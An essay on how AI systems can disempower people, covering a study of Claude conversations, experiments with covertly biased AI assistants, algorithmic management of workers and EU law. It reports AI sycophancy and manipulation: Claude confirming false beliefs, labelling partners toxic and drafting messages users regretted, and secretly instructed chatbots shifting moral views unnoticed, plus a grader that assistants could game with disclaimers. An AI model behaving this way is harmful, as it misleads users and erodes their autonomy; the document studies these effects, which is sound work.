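A conversation with an AI assistant is disempowering to the extent that it gives a person false beliefs, distorts his value judgments, or leads him to act against his values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest he cares about. The assistant might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might leave his facts alone but pressure him, without his realising, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or he might be clear about both the facts and his values, but run short of time and submit an AI-written comment that misstates his position.

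The definition of empowerment leaves out how many options a person has. A prisoner could count as empowered if he understood his situation and acted on his own values within it, even though he would lack independence.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models do most of the reading. A small Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form of distortion and summarised the patterns. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, though this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

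Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates for mild, moderate and severe cases. The last column shows how often Sharma and colleagues found signs that a distortion had actually occurred.

| Form | What the model looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms doubtful or false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
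| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands value-laden decisions or messages to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

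In the value-judgement cases, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to leave. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. In the action cases, Claude wrote complete messages to romantic interests, sometimes specifying which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying.

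Some people sent messages Claude had written to partners, former partners or relatives, often word for word, and then told Claude they regretted it. The study's examples of their reactions include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages led to arguments or to the recipient blocking the sender.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Approval was above average in those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for each of its three forms. It was below average when there were signs that a user had actually made an inauthentic judgement or acted against their values. These lower ratings are limited evidence, because such cases were often identified by the user's regret, and people tend to give poor ratings to conversations they regret. Approval stayed above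 average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them.

The ratings matter because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training of this kind may not make the problem worse, but it offers little protection.

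### Why the study mostly measures potential

A transcript rarely reveals what someone values. If a woman asks Claude to write a break-up message and sends it, a researcher can't tell whether she would have written much the same message herself. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning circumstances in which it could occur. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient's medicines and information, which creates a risk but harms the patient's autonomy only if the doctor acts against what the patient sees as their own interest.

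The potential for disempowerment is an especially poor guide to actual harm when it comes to value judgements. The model gave high ratings for this potential to users who kept asking for moral verdicts, whether or not their values changed. A man who asked his priest the same questions every week would be rated just as high, though his values might be unusually settled.

Sharma and colleagues found no actual value distortion in the December sample, but they may have missed some. They saw each conversation separately, so they could detect a distortion only if the user revealed it there. Someone who realises a month later that she has adopted Claude's opinion of her husband has little reason to go back and say so. They therefore think their counts of actual distortion are probably too low. Regret can also make distortion seem more common than it is, because a person may disown a message that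 got her blocked when she would have called it her own if it had worked.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started giving ratings. Researchers need experiments to find out whether AI changes what people think.

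### Influence that people don't notice

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third, the control group, wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, based on the now outdated GPT-3, that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. People with the assistant wrote most of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, yet they were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

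10% of people noticed the assistant's slant when it matched their own opinion, compared with 30% when it didn't. A person who already leans one way may therefore be especially unlikely to notice that software is pushing her further in that direction.

Later work extended this to weightier subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In two experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that participants' attitudes moved towards the position the AI's suggestions favoured, and that most participants were unaware of the bias (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024).

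Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. AI suggestions typically appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then put more effort into judging the suggestion and less into searching for their own ideas. Seeing a suggestion about a topic made people more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that having the final say over whether to use AI-generated material doesn't by itself give a person control.

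AI's influence can also outlast its use. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people classify images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI system gave good advice on most images but was always wrong about one kind. In the third experiment, people who had not yet seen its advice misclassified 7% of the images of that kind. Those who started with its advice misclassified 37%, and still misclassified 33% after the researchers switched it off. About 81% of participants noticed that the system made mistakes, so noticing a system's faults is not enough to stop people from copying them.

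*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the caseworker's problem, because it studies moral values rather than a way of classifying cells. In the study, 53 people rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to push low ratings up and high ratings down.

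| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings the chatbot tried to raise (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Ratings the chatbot tried to lower (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |

Ratings of acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. But the persuasive chatbot almost always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, though choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been more convincing. The researchers also infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them.

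Together, these experiments are good evidence that AI can change people's opinions without their noticing, and weaker evidence that it changes their deeper values. In all of them, researchers deliberately biased the AI. Ordinary products may have weaker effects, or push people in directions nobody chose.

### Wanting to defer

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that approval ratings may also be high because people have a robust desire to defer. Anthropic's summary notes that users asked Claude what to do and it told them; they weren't passively manipulated. The researchers don't think deference is bad in itself, since children properly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to accept another person's authority.

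The ratings don't show whether people want to defer. Someone who asks whether her boyfriend loves her may want reassurance more than a judgment, and she could give a thumbs up for either. People's willingness to defer also seems to depend on the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they are reluctant to let machines make morally serious decisions that affect others.

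People who want to defer can still do so autonomously, provided they delegate rather than abdicate. But delegating is harder when the question is about values, because a person needs a fair idea of what her adviser stands for to know what she is handing over. A Catholic who asks her priest about divorce knows which teaching he will draw on, but someone who asks a chatbot may have little idea which values lie behind its answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore want more research on the values different models express, so that users can give informed consent.

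To take the judgement back, she also needs to keep forming her own views. If she stops, she may have nothing to compare the advice with and may not notice when it goes against what she cares about.

The caseworker can reasonably rely on the software to check whether a claim arrived late. But part of her role is to weigh excuses, such as having to look after a parent. If she leaves that judgment to the software, she might fail the applicant even though she chose autonomously to defer.

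### Comparing views after a delay

Anyone can run a simple check on whether AI is changing her values:

1. Before consulting the AI, she writes down her view, her main reasons and how sure she is.
2. She consults it as usual.
3. Two weeks later, she answers the question again without rereading anything, and then compares her answers.
4. If her view has changed, she explains why in her own words, including the best argument for her old view. Then she looks up what the AI told her.

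The delay helps to separate a lasting change from agreement in the moment. The result still needs interpreting:

| After the delay | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She holds the same view more firmly | The AI may only have agreed with her | Look for the best opposing argument |
| She has a new view and can defend it | The AI persuaded her | Keep the new view |
| She has a new view but can't say why | She absorbed it | Reconsider the question from her original notes |
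| She has a new view because she trusts the AI | She deferred | Ask whether she knows what it stands for and could still disagree |

Writing down a view first makes influence visible but doesn't prevent it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot had people decide whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad before showing them a biased AI system's answer. When its answer differed from theirs, people changed their answer about 33% of the time, and using the system repeatedly made their own judgements more biased. People can also repeat an argument fluently without having considered it, so restating their reasons doesn't prove that their values are their own. The check therefore also asks for the best argument on the other side.

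The caseworker already records her view before she sees each ranking, but a year of rankings may have affected what she now writes. She needs to compare her recent views with decisions she made before the software arrived. Suppose she accepted the excuse in eight of 12 late claims then, and in four of 12 similar claims now. If her chance of accepting each excuse had stayed at 50%, a fall of four or more would still happen by chance about one time in 13, so she should use more files. A comparison with caseworkers who don't use the software would also help, in case a change in the law made everyone stricter.

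If the change is real, she should decide what to do about it, within the law. The results should go to her and not to her manager, who could otherwise use the check to enforce the office's values.

### Slowing people down and returning the question

Buijsman and colleagues suggest adding "positive friction", which means deliberately making software less smooth to use so people stop and reflect. For example, the caseworker's screen could ask for her reasons before it displays the ranking. They admit there is little evidence yet that friction protects people's values.

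Some evidence suggests that prompts and warnings improve people's use of AI advice. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which prompts to examine AI advice reduced overreliance. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used their tissue images again and found that warnings helped. People copied the AI's bias less when the researchers told them it was wrong 20% of the time than when they told them it was right 80% of the time. But people who received a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

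Warnings seem to work less well for opinions. Teng and colleagues report that biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when researchers had warned them about the bias beforehand. One possible reason is that a person who doubts advice about a tissue image can look at the cells again, but has no comparable way to check an opinion on the death penalty.

Friction also becomes less effective with repetition. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its permission requests, and a caseworker who had to justify every decision might soon paste in the same sentence each time.

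Buijsman and colleagues also want AI systems to adapt to each user's values, instead of users adapting to the systems' values. This could help people whose values differ from the largely Western ones built into many models. But flattering agreement was the most common source of potential reality distortion in the Claude study, and an assistant that closely adapts to a user's values might stop challenging the user.

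An assistant could also return moral questions to the user. If a man asks whether he is a bad son, it could ask what he thinks he owes his father. Sharma and colleagues favour this approach in their rating scheme, which gives the lowest rating for value distortion when Claude helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. But they didn't test whether people who receive such replies end up with more authentic values.

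There are several reasons to be cautious about returning a question instead of answering it. Users may prefer a direct answer, so a company that withheld one could lose them to a competitor. An adult who has thought hard about a question and wants a second opinion might reasonably find the refusal patronising. Someone in acute crisis needs practical help first, as Sharma and colleagues accept. Returning the question also doesn't remove the assistant's influence, since asking the man what he owes his father suggests that he owes him something.

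An assistant can also appear to return a question to the person without actually doing so. The researchers' automated grader sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". If developers used such a grader to train an assistant to preserve people's agency, the assistant might do little more than add polite disclaimers.

A better approach is to ask for the user's view first, then answer and include the strongest consideration on the other side. This respects her wish for advice and gives her something to compare it with. In the benefits office, the software could ask the caseworker for a written reason only when she abandons her first view over a question of fairness rather than fact. With 37 files a day, judging and overriding take about 472 of her 480 minutes, which leaves time for a one-minute note on about eight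 files.

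## How to check that the person can refuse or leave

A caseworker with sound judgement and values of her own may still approve a refusal she thinks is wrong, because she could lose her job for overriding it.

A tiny risk on each file can add up to a large one over a year. With a quota of 37 files a day and one wrong recommendation in 20, a caseworker who catches every error writes about 407 overrides in a 220-day working year. If each override has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting her dismissed, her chance of losing her job within the year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁷, or about a third. Joan, who approves everything, runs no such risk. The penalty therefore falls hardest on the people who do the job best, and over several years the office will tend to lose them and keep people like Joan.

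Even if Joan's manager has never punished anyone for overriding the system, that doesn't show that overriding is safe, because it may be that nobody in her office tries. By Pettit's test of non-domination, his power to punish her for it already makes her unfree. The office has to find out what would happen to someone who refused, even if nobody has.

### Overriding, contesting and leaving

Overriding changes the result in one file, while contesting changes the rules that produce results, such as the quota or how the software ranks claims. Leaving means ending the arrangement without losing one's livelihood or a service one depends on.

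A person can have one of these powers without the others. Suppose the software ranks claims from people in hostels too low because they have no fixed address. Ruth's staff agreement lets her override each of those recommendations safely, but she might do so for years while her colleagues approve the same mistake. To stop the mistake, she has to be able to challenge the ranking. An applicant can appeal against a refusal but can't take the claim to a rival benefits office.

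The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that managers listen more carefully to complaints from someone who might leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. A caseworker who finds another job solves her own problem, but the applicants from the hostel still get the wrong letters.

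### An opioid-risk score

Some American doctors use software that leaves prescribing decisions to them, though one of the options may endanger their careers. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, analyses state records of controlled-drug prescriptions. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, the software gives each patient separate scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. It also calculates an overdose risk score from details such as the dosage and the number of doctors and pharmacies involved. Bamboo Health says hundreds of health care facilities and five of the six largest pharmacy retailers use it.

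Bamboo Health presents NarxCare as an aid to the "review" that prescribers and pharmacists carry out (*NarxCare User Manual v2.0*, 2024). Bamboo Health (2021) also announced that a peer-reviewed study, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, had found the score effective as an initial screening tool. Bamboo Health (2023) said in slides that a newer version of the overdose score would display the main factors behind the result, which should help a doctor judge when to disagree.

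On this description, a doctor can override any score. Buijsman and colleagues object that doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk losing their licences and possibly being prosecuted. They also give an example of a mistake that a doctor could easily correct. The software screens a patient's whole purchase history, which may include painkillers for a pet, and doesn't take this innocent explanation into account. A doctor can learn it by asking, but if she then prescribes, she relies on a fact that whoever later reviews her prescribing may not see.

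There is better evidence that this threat exists than of how often anyone carries it out. HCN's *As AI Algorithms Monitor Opioid Prescriptions, Questions Arise About Accuracy* cites doctors' reports of legal trouble and lost licences after such systems flagged them, but it is a brief secondary account and gives no count. Licensing boards and prosecutors impose these penalties, not Bamboo Health, so a more accurate score wouldn't remove the danger by itself. Seeing even a few colleagues punished can make a doctor cautious.

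Doctors need to be able to depart from scores like these. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that a different tool, from the health records company Epic, had flagged as high risk only 185 (about 8%) of 2,362 patients who overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Those figures don't measure NarxCare's accuracy, but the pain specialist Lynn Webster says in the same article that neither tool should be treated as authoritative, and that both can do harm if used punitively.

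Leaving offers little protection here. Bamboo Health's technology runs the prescription databases in more than 40 states and territories, so a doctor who changes jobs will probably still have her prescriptions recorded in a similar system. If one pharmacy turns a patient away, the next may see the same score. Contesting the rules is more promising. Critics have petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration about NarxCare, and the agency was considering a second petition in March 2026.

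### Software that directs workers

Many other people who take instructions from software have much less protection than doctors, whose profession backs them. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as using software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally did. Examples include setting schedules, timing work and penalising poor performance.

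The survey behind that paper covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition includes tools that only collect data, and many of them don't use AI. Tools that evaluate workers are the most relevant to refusal, because they can penalise workers for refusing. About 90% of American firms used these, compared with only 35% of European firms and 11% of Japanese firms.

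Managers in the survey also reported benefits. Some 60% said the tools improved their own decisions, partly by giving them more information and autonomy. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, though managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Consistent software might also help workers whose manager saves the best shifts for friends. The managers were judging their own decisions, so their answers are some evidence that software can add to the discretion of the person using it, but not that the people receiving the instructions gained any.

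Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, raised by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Managers said that almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives, but workers may see it differently. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* reports that one in three of the roughly 1,400 workers it surveyed were uninformed about the software. UNI Europa is a trade union federation and its respondents may not be typical, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. But a firm could easily consult a few representatives and leave most of its staff uninformed.

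App-based work gives more direct evidence of what workers risk by refusing. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, so up to one worker in six had wrongly lost access to their income. In interviews across a dozen countries, drivers also said they accepted rides they thought unsafe because turning them down could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The article is by two researchers at Human Rights Watch, which campaigns on this issue, and it doesn't give the number of drivers who said this. But the drivers' reasoning makes sense if a low rating can end their work.

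A system can penalize refusal even if nobody at the company decides to. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its software reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work. The software made no exception for riders who were ill or on strike. It therefore counted striking as unreliability, although a strike is one of the few ways workers can contest a system's rules together.

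Platform workers can log off whenever they like, which the caseworker can't. This freedom is more useful to a student who delivers meals two evenings a week than to someone who needs the money that day. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. More than half had gone a full day in the past year without a proper meal because they couldn't afford one. Few of them could have afforded to stay logged off for a month.

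### When the client is an AI agent

RentAHuman, a website that appeared in February 2026, takes this arrangement further. People list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents can hire them for jobs that need a body, such as collecting a parcel or checking whether a shop is open. It is unclear how much paid work the site produces. A count of completed and paid jobs would be much better evidence than the number of sign-ups, which shows only how many people would like the work.

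Someone who does an occasional errand for an agent can refuse or leave and lose almost nothing. Contesting the terms is harder. If an agent asks her to photograph a private house and she thinks this is wrong, she can decline, but she may not know whose agent it is or whom to complain to. The agent can also offer the job to the next person on the list, so her refusal doesn't protect the people in the house. If such work became her main income, she would have the drivers' problem as well, possibly with no company that accepted responsibility for it.

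### The moral crumple zone

A person who can't refuse may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

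One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, not that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the blame fell on them, though other people had designed the panel.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that companies take a risk when they describe a system as autonomous. The word suggests that the machine decided, which helps shift blame by hiding the people who set its permissions and approved its use. The system often depends on people such as data annotators and junior operators on short contracts to correct its errors, and they may face liability when it fails. A short contract also makes it hard for a junior operator to refuse what they are asked to do.

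The idea of a crumple zone can also excuse too much. If Ruth has time to read a file and can override safely, but approves it unread because she wants to go home, she is responsible for the mistake and is not a crumple zone. To tell the cases apart, we can ask whether the person could have seen that something was wrong, had time to act, and could have acted without serious harm to herself. The caseworker with 60 files and 30 unread approvals did not have time. Joan arguably could not have seen that something was wrong, because she has been kept from the software's record, and she certainly could not have acted safely, because she can lose her job for overriding.

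Moral crumple zones also make staying riskier. The caseworker risks a poor appraisal if she overrides the system, and being held responsible for a wrongful refusal if she approves its decision. She can then protect herself only by leaving, which she may not be able to afford.

### The right to a human decision

Law can make some refusals easier. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people generally have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

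The Dutch data protection authority applied this rule to Uber in August 2026 and fined the company €824,990,000. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently shut some out over ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human took part in these decisions, although a driver without an account can't earn anything from the app.

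*Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the investigation covered Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022 and that the company said it would appeal. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights group in 2020. The fine came six years later, a long wait for a driver who needed the money that week, and it doesn't go to the drivers.

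Drivers have also tried to contest the rules. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a Dutch collective action in which a foundation alleges that Uber unlawfully uses an opaque automated system to decide which rides drivers are offered and how much they earn. If the foundation wins, the result could change how the system treats every driver, which an appeal against a single suspension cannot do.

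In the benefits office, Article 22 mainly protects the applicants. A caseworker's token signature doesn't take a decision outside the article. European data protection authorities have said that whoever reviews a decision must have the authority and competence to change it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. An applicant whom Joan refused could therefore argue that the decision was automated, since Joan never disagrees with the software. This gives her office a legal reason, apart from any concern for Joan, to make it safe for her to override the software.

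The caseworker herself can use Article 22 only if software alone makes a significant decision about her, such as ending her contract because she works slowly. If her manager reads the software's report and then dismisses her, the article may not help.

The article could also change, because under a European Commission proposal it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to this change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that member states had dropped it from a draft compromise. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that governments agreed their position in October 2026 and then had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the final wording is not settled.

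### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with all three powers. It covers people who work through apps, about 43 million in the EU. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers have a right to human review of significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and give workers a private channel to talk to one another and organise. These requirements make it easier for workers to challenge a rule as well as a single result.

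The directive also makes leaving a platform, or being removed from it, less financially damaging. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes she is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Employees usually have a minimum wage and sick pay, so they have a better chance of saving money.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give the people who review automated decisions the authority to override them, and bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating reviewers for using it. A caseworker would benefit from the same protection. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can override a system, but doesn't protect them from retaliation for doing so. A reviewer at a delivery company may therefore be better protected when overriding software than a caseworker whose decisions affect whether a family can pay its rent.

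Most states haven't put these rules into effect. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the Platform Work Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. The main provisions of a draft law covering the rest of the Czech rules should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

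Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight other countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. Trade unions also warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Until a state acts, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late states, but such fines also come years after the worker needed help. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive protecting whistle-blowers.

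Even a law passed in time may not cover people who work for a subcontractor. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses this problem in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help. Without one, a platform can direct a courier through its software while another company employs her, and each company can send her to the other when she complains.

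### What each refusal would cost the caseworker

The role specification drafted earlier lets the caseworker override, hold files and suspend a type of recommendation, but it doesn't cover what happens to her afterwards. It needs a ninth clause, modelled on the directive's protection for reviewers:

9. Nobody may dismiss her, discipline her or deny her a promotion because she overrode a recommendation, held a file or challenged a rule in good faith.

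This protection would stop her managers from counting her overrides and treating a high number as misconduct. If they worry that it would also protect someone who overrides at random, they could still check the quality of her decisions on a sample of files and retrain her if the decisions are poor.

The office should then check whether the clause works. It could compare what happens to people who override often and people who rarely do, but with so few people it could learn only a limited amount. Suppose six of the 20 caseworkers who override most lose their contracts, compared with two of the 20 who override least. If overriding made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The office would learn more by reading the dismissal rules and by having someone independent of management interview former staff, who have less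 to lose by answering honestly.

Whether she can leave needs a separate check, because the office controls only part of what makes leaving hard. It also depends on how long she could live on her savings, how long she would take to find similar work, and the law on unemployment benefits. In Germany, for example, someone who resigns without good cause normally gets no unemployment benefit for the first twelve weeks.

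You can fill in the checklist below with the worker, since she knows about drawbacks to refusing or leaving that her managers don't. If no one named in the last column is willing to act, she doesn't have the power listed in the first column in practice.

| If she does this | What could it cost her? | Who could lower the cost, and how? |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides a recommendation | Fifteen minutes and a mark against her in her appraisal | Her manager, by allowing for the time in her quota and removing override counts from appraisals |
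| Holds a refusal for five days | A missed target, while the applicant waits for money | Her manager, by excluding held files from targets; legislators, by allowing provisional payments |
| Suspends a type of recommendation | Resentment from colleagues who now have more files to judge | The office's directors, by keeping reserve staff |
| Challenges the quota or a software update | A reputation for being difficult, or a contract that nobody renews | Staff representatives, by bringing the complaint in their own name; legislators, by banning retaliation |
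| Declines to take the blame for an error she couldn't have caught | A disciplinary hearing | The directors, by keeping a record of what her screen displayed and how much time she had |
| Asks to work without the software | Slower work and perhaps a transfer | Her manager, by setting a separate quota for unaided work |
| Resigns | Her wages, her pension contributions and a good reference | The office, by guaranteeing a neutral reference; legislators, by paying benefits to people who resign over a well-founded objection |

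## Whether personal safeguards last when institutions need people less

The nine clauses of the caseworker's role specification protect her from a manager who wants her to stop judging files, but not from an office that no longer wants caseworkers. Suppose a new version of the software assesses self-employed applicants' accounts as well as she does, at a hundredth of the cost. Clause 9 stops the office from punishing her for overriding the software, but the office can let her contract run out without replacing her and still honour every clause for the remaining staff.

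Clause 8 requires the staff representatives to agree to any change in the document. Their bargaining power, though, comes largely from the office's need for staff to clear its files. European data protection law gives the office another reason to keep somebody at the desk because it restricts fully automated decisions, but legislators can authorise exceptions.

### Why institutions have needed people

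Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from one office to whole societies. They don't assume that any AI system seeks power, or that AI improves in sudden jumps. Situational disempowerment concerns one person's beliefs, values and actions, whereas their subject is humanity's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their argument has six steps:

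1. Large institutions serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep institutions in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because institutions can't run without their work and thought.
3. If AI can do that work, institutions will depend on people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
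4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can spread to the rest.
6. If the losses go far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

Much depends on the unintended influence in step 2, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns money from her own work. If AI did most of the work, wages would dwindle, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

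Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs needed people to spread them. A harmful ideology could last for generations, but one that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an ideology could keep spreading even while its human followers did badly.

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is a counterexample, since it found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, but Norwegians had built their democratic institutions before the oil money arrived.

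The caseworker is part of this check on government. When legislators pass a harsh rule, thousands of officials decide how to apply it, and if enough of them make allowances, the rule loses much of its force. Software would apply the rule as written. That has some advantages, because officials also use their discretion to favour friends or punish people they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might be less corrupt and provide better services, but its citizens would have fewer ways to influence it.

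### How one loss makes the others harder to resist

Kulveit and colleagues question whether institutions can be relied on to correct one another. If wages collapsed, for example, voters could have the government tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but they argue that this would shift the burden onto the state. The government would gain power over the people it pays, and it would have less reason to keep them productive and cooperative because it would depend less on their taxes.

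Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people gains power over what they read and believe. If voters get more control over the government, AI-made culture that changes their views also has more influence on what the government does. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

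Some of the damage may come before AI can do the work. If an office expects software to judge all its claims in five years, it has little reason to train new caseworkers, and young people have little reason to learn the job. The resulting shortage of skilled staff then gives the office a reason to buy the software sooner.

People might end up poor if AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they might be richer than ever and still lose their influence. The second outcome would be much better to live through, but being comfortable would not mean that people governed themselves. The pressures in both directions are plausible but unmeasured, so the argument is a reason to watch for these losses rather than a forecast of how fast they will come.

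### What the replies leave to people without capital

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but questions whether their influence would pass to AI. If AI systems don't earn money for themselves, all income will go to the people who own the machines, and they will still decide what the economy produces and which films and books sell. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax more than half of it and give it to people.

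Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from Millidge (2025) about English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that capital doesn't guarantee lasting power. But the landowners lost power to other people, so it doesn't show that owners as a class would lose power to machines, and the reply about ownership is still a good one for owners.

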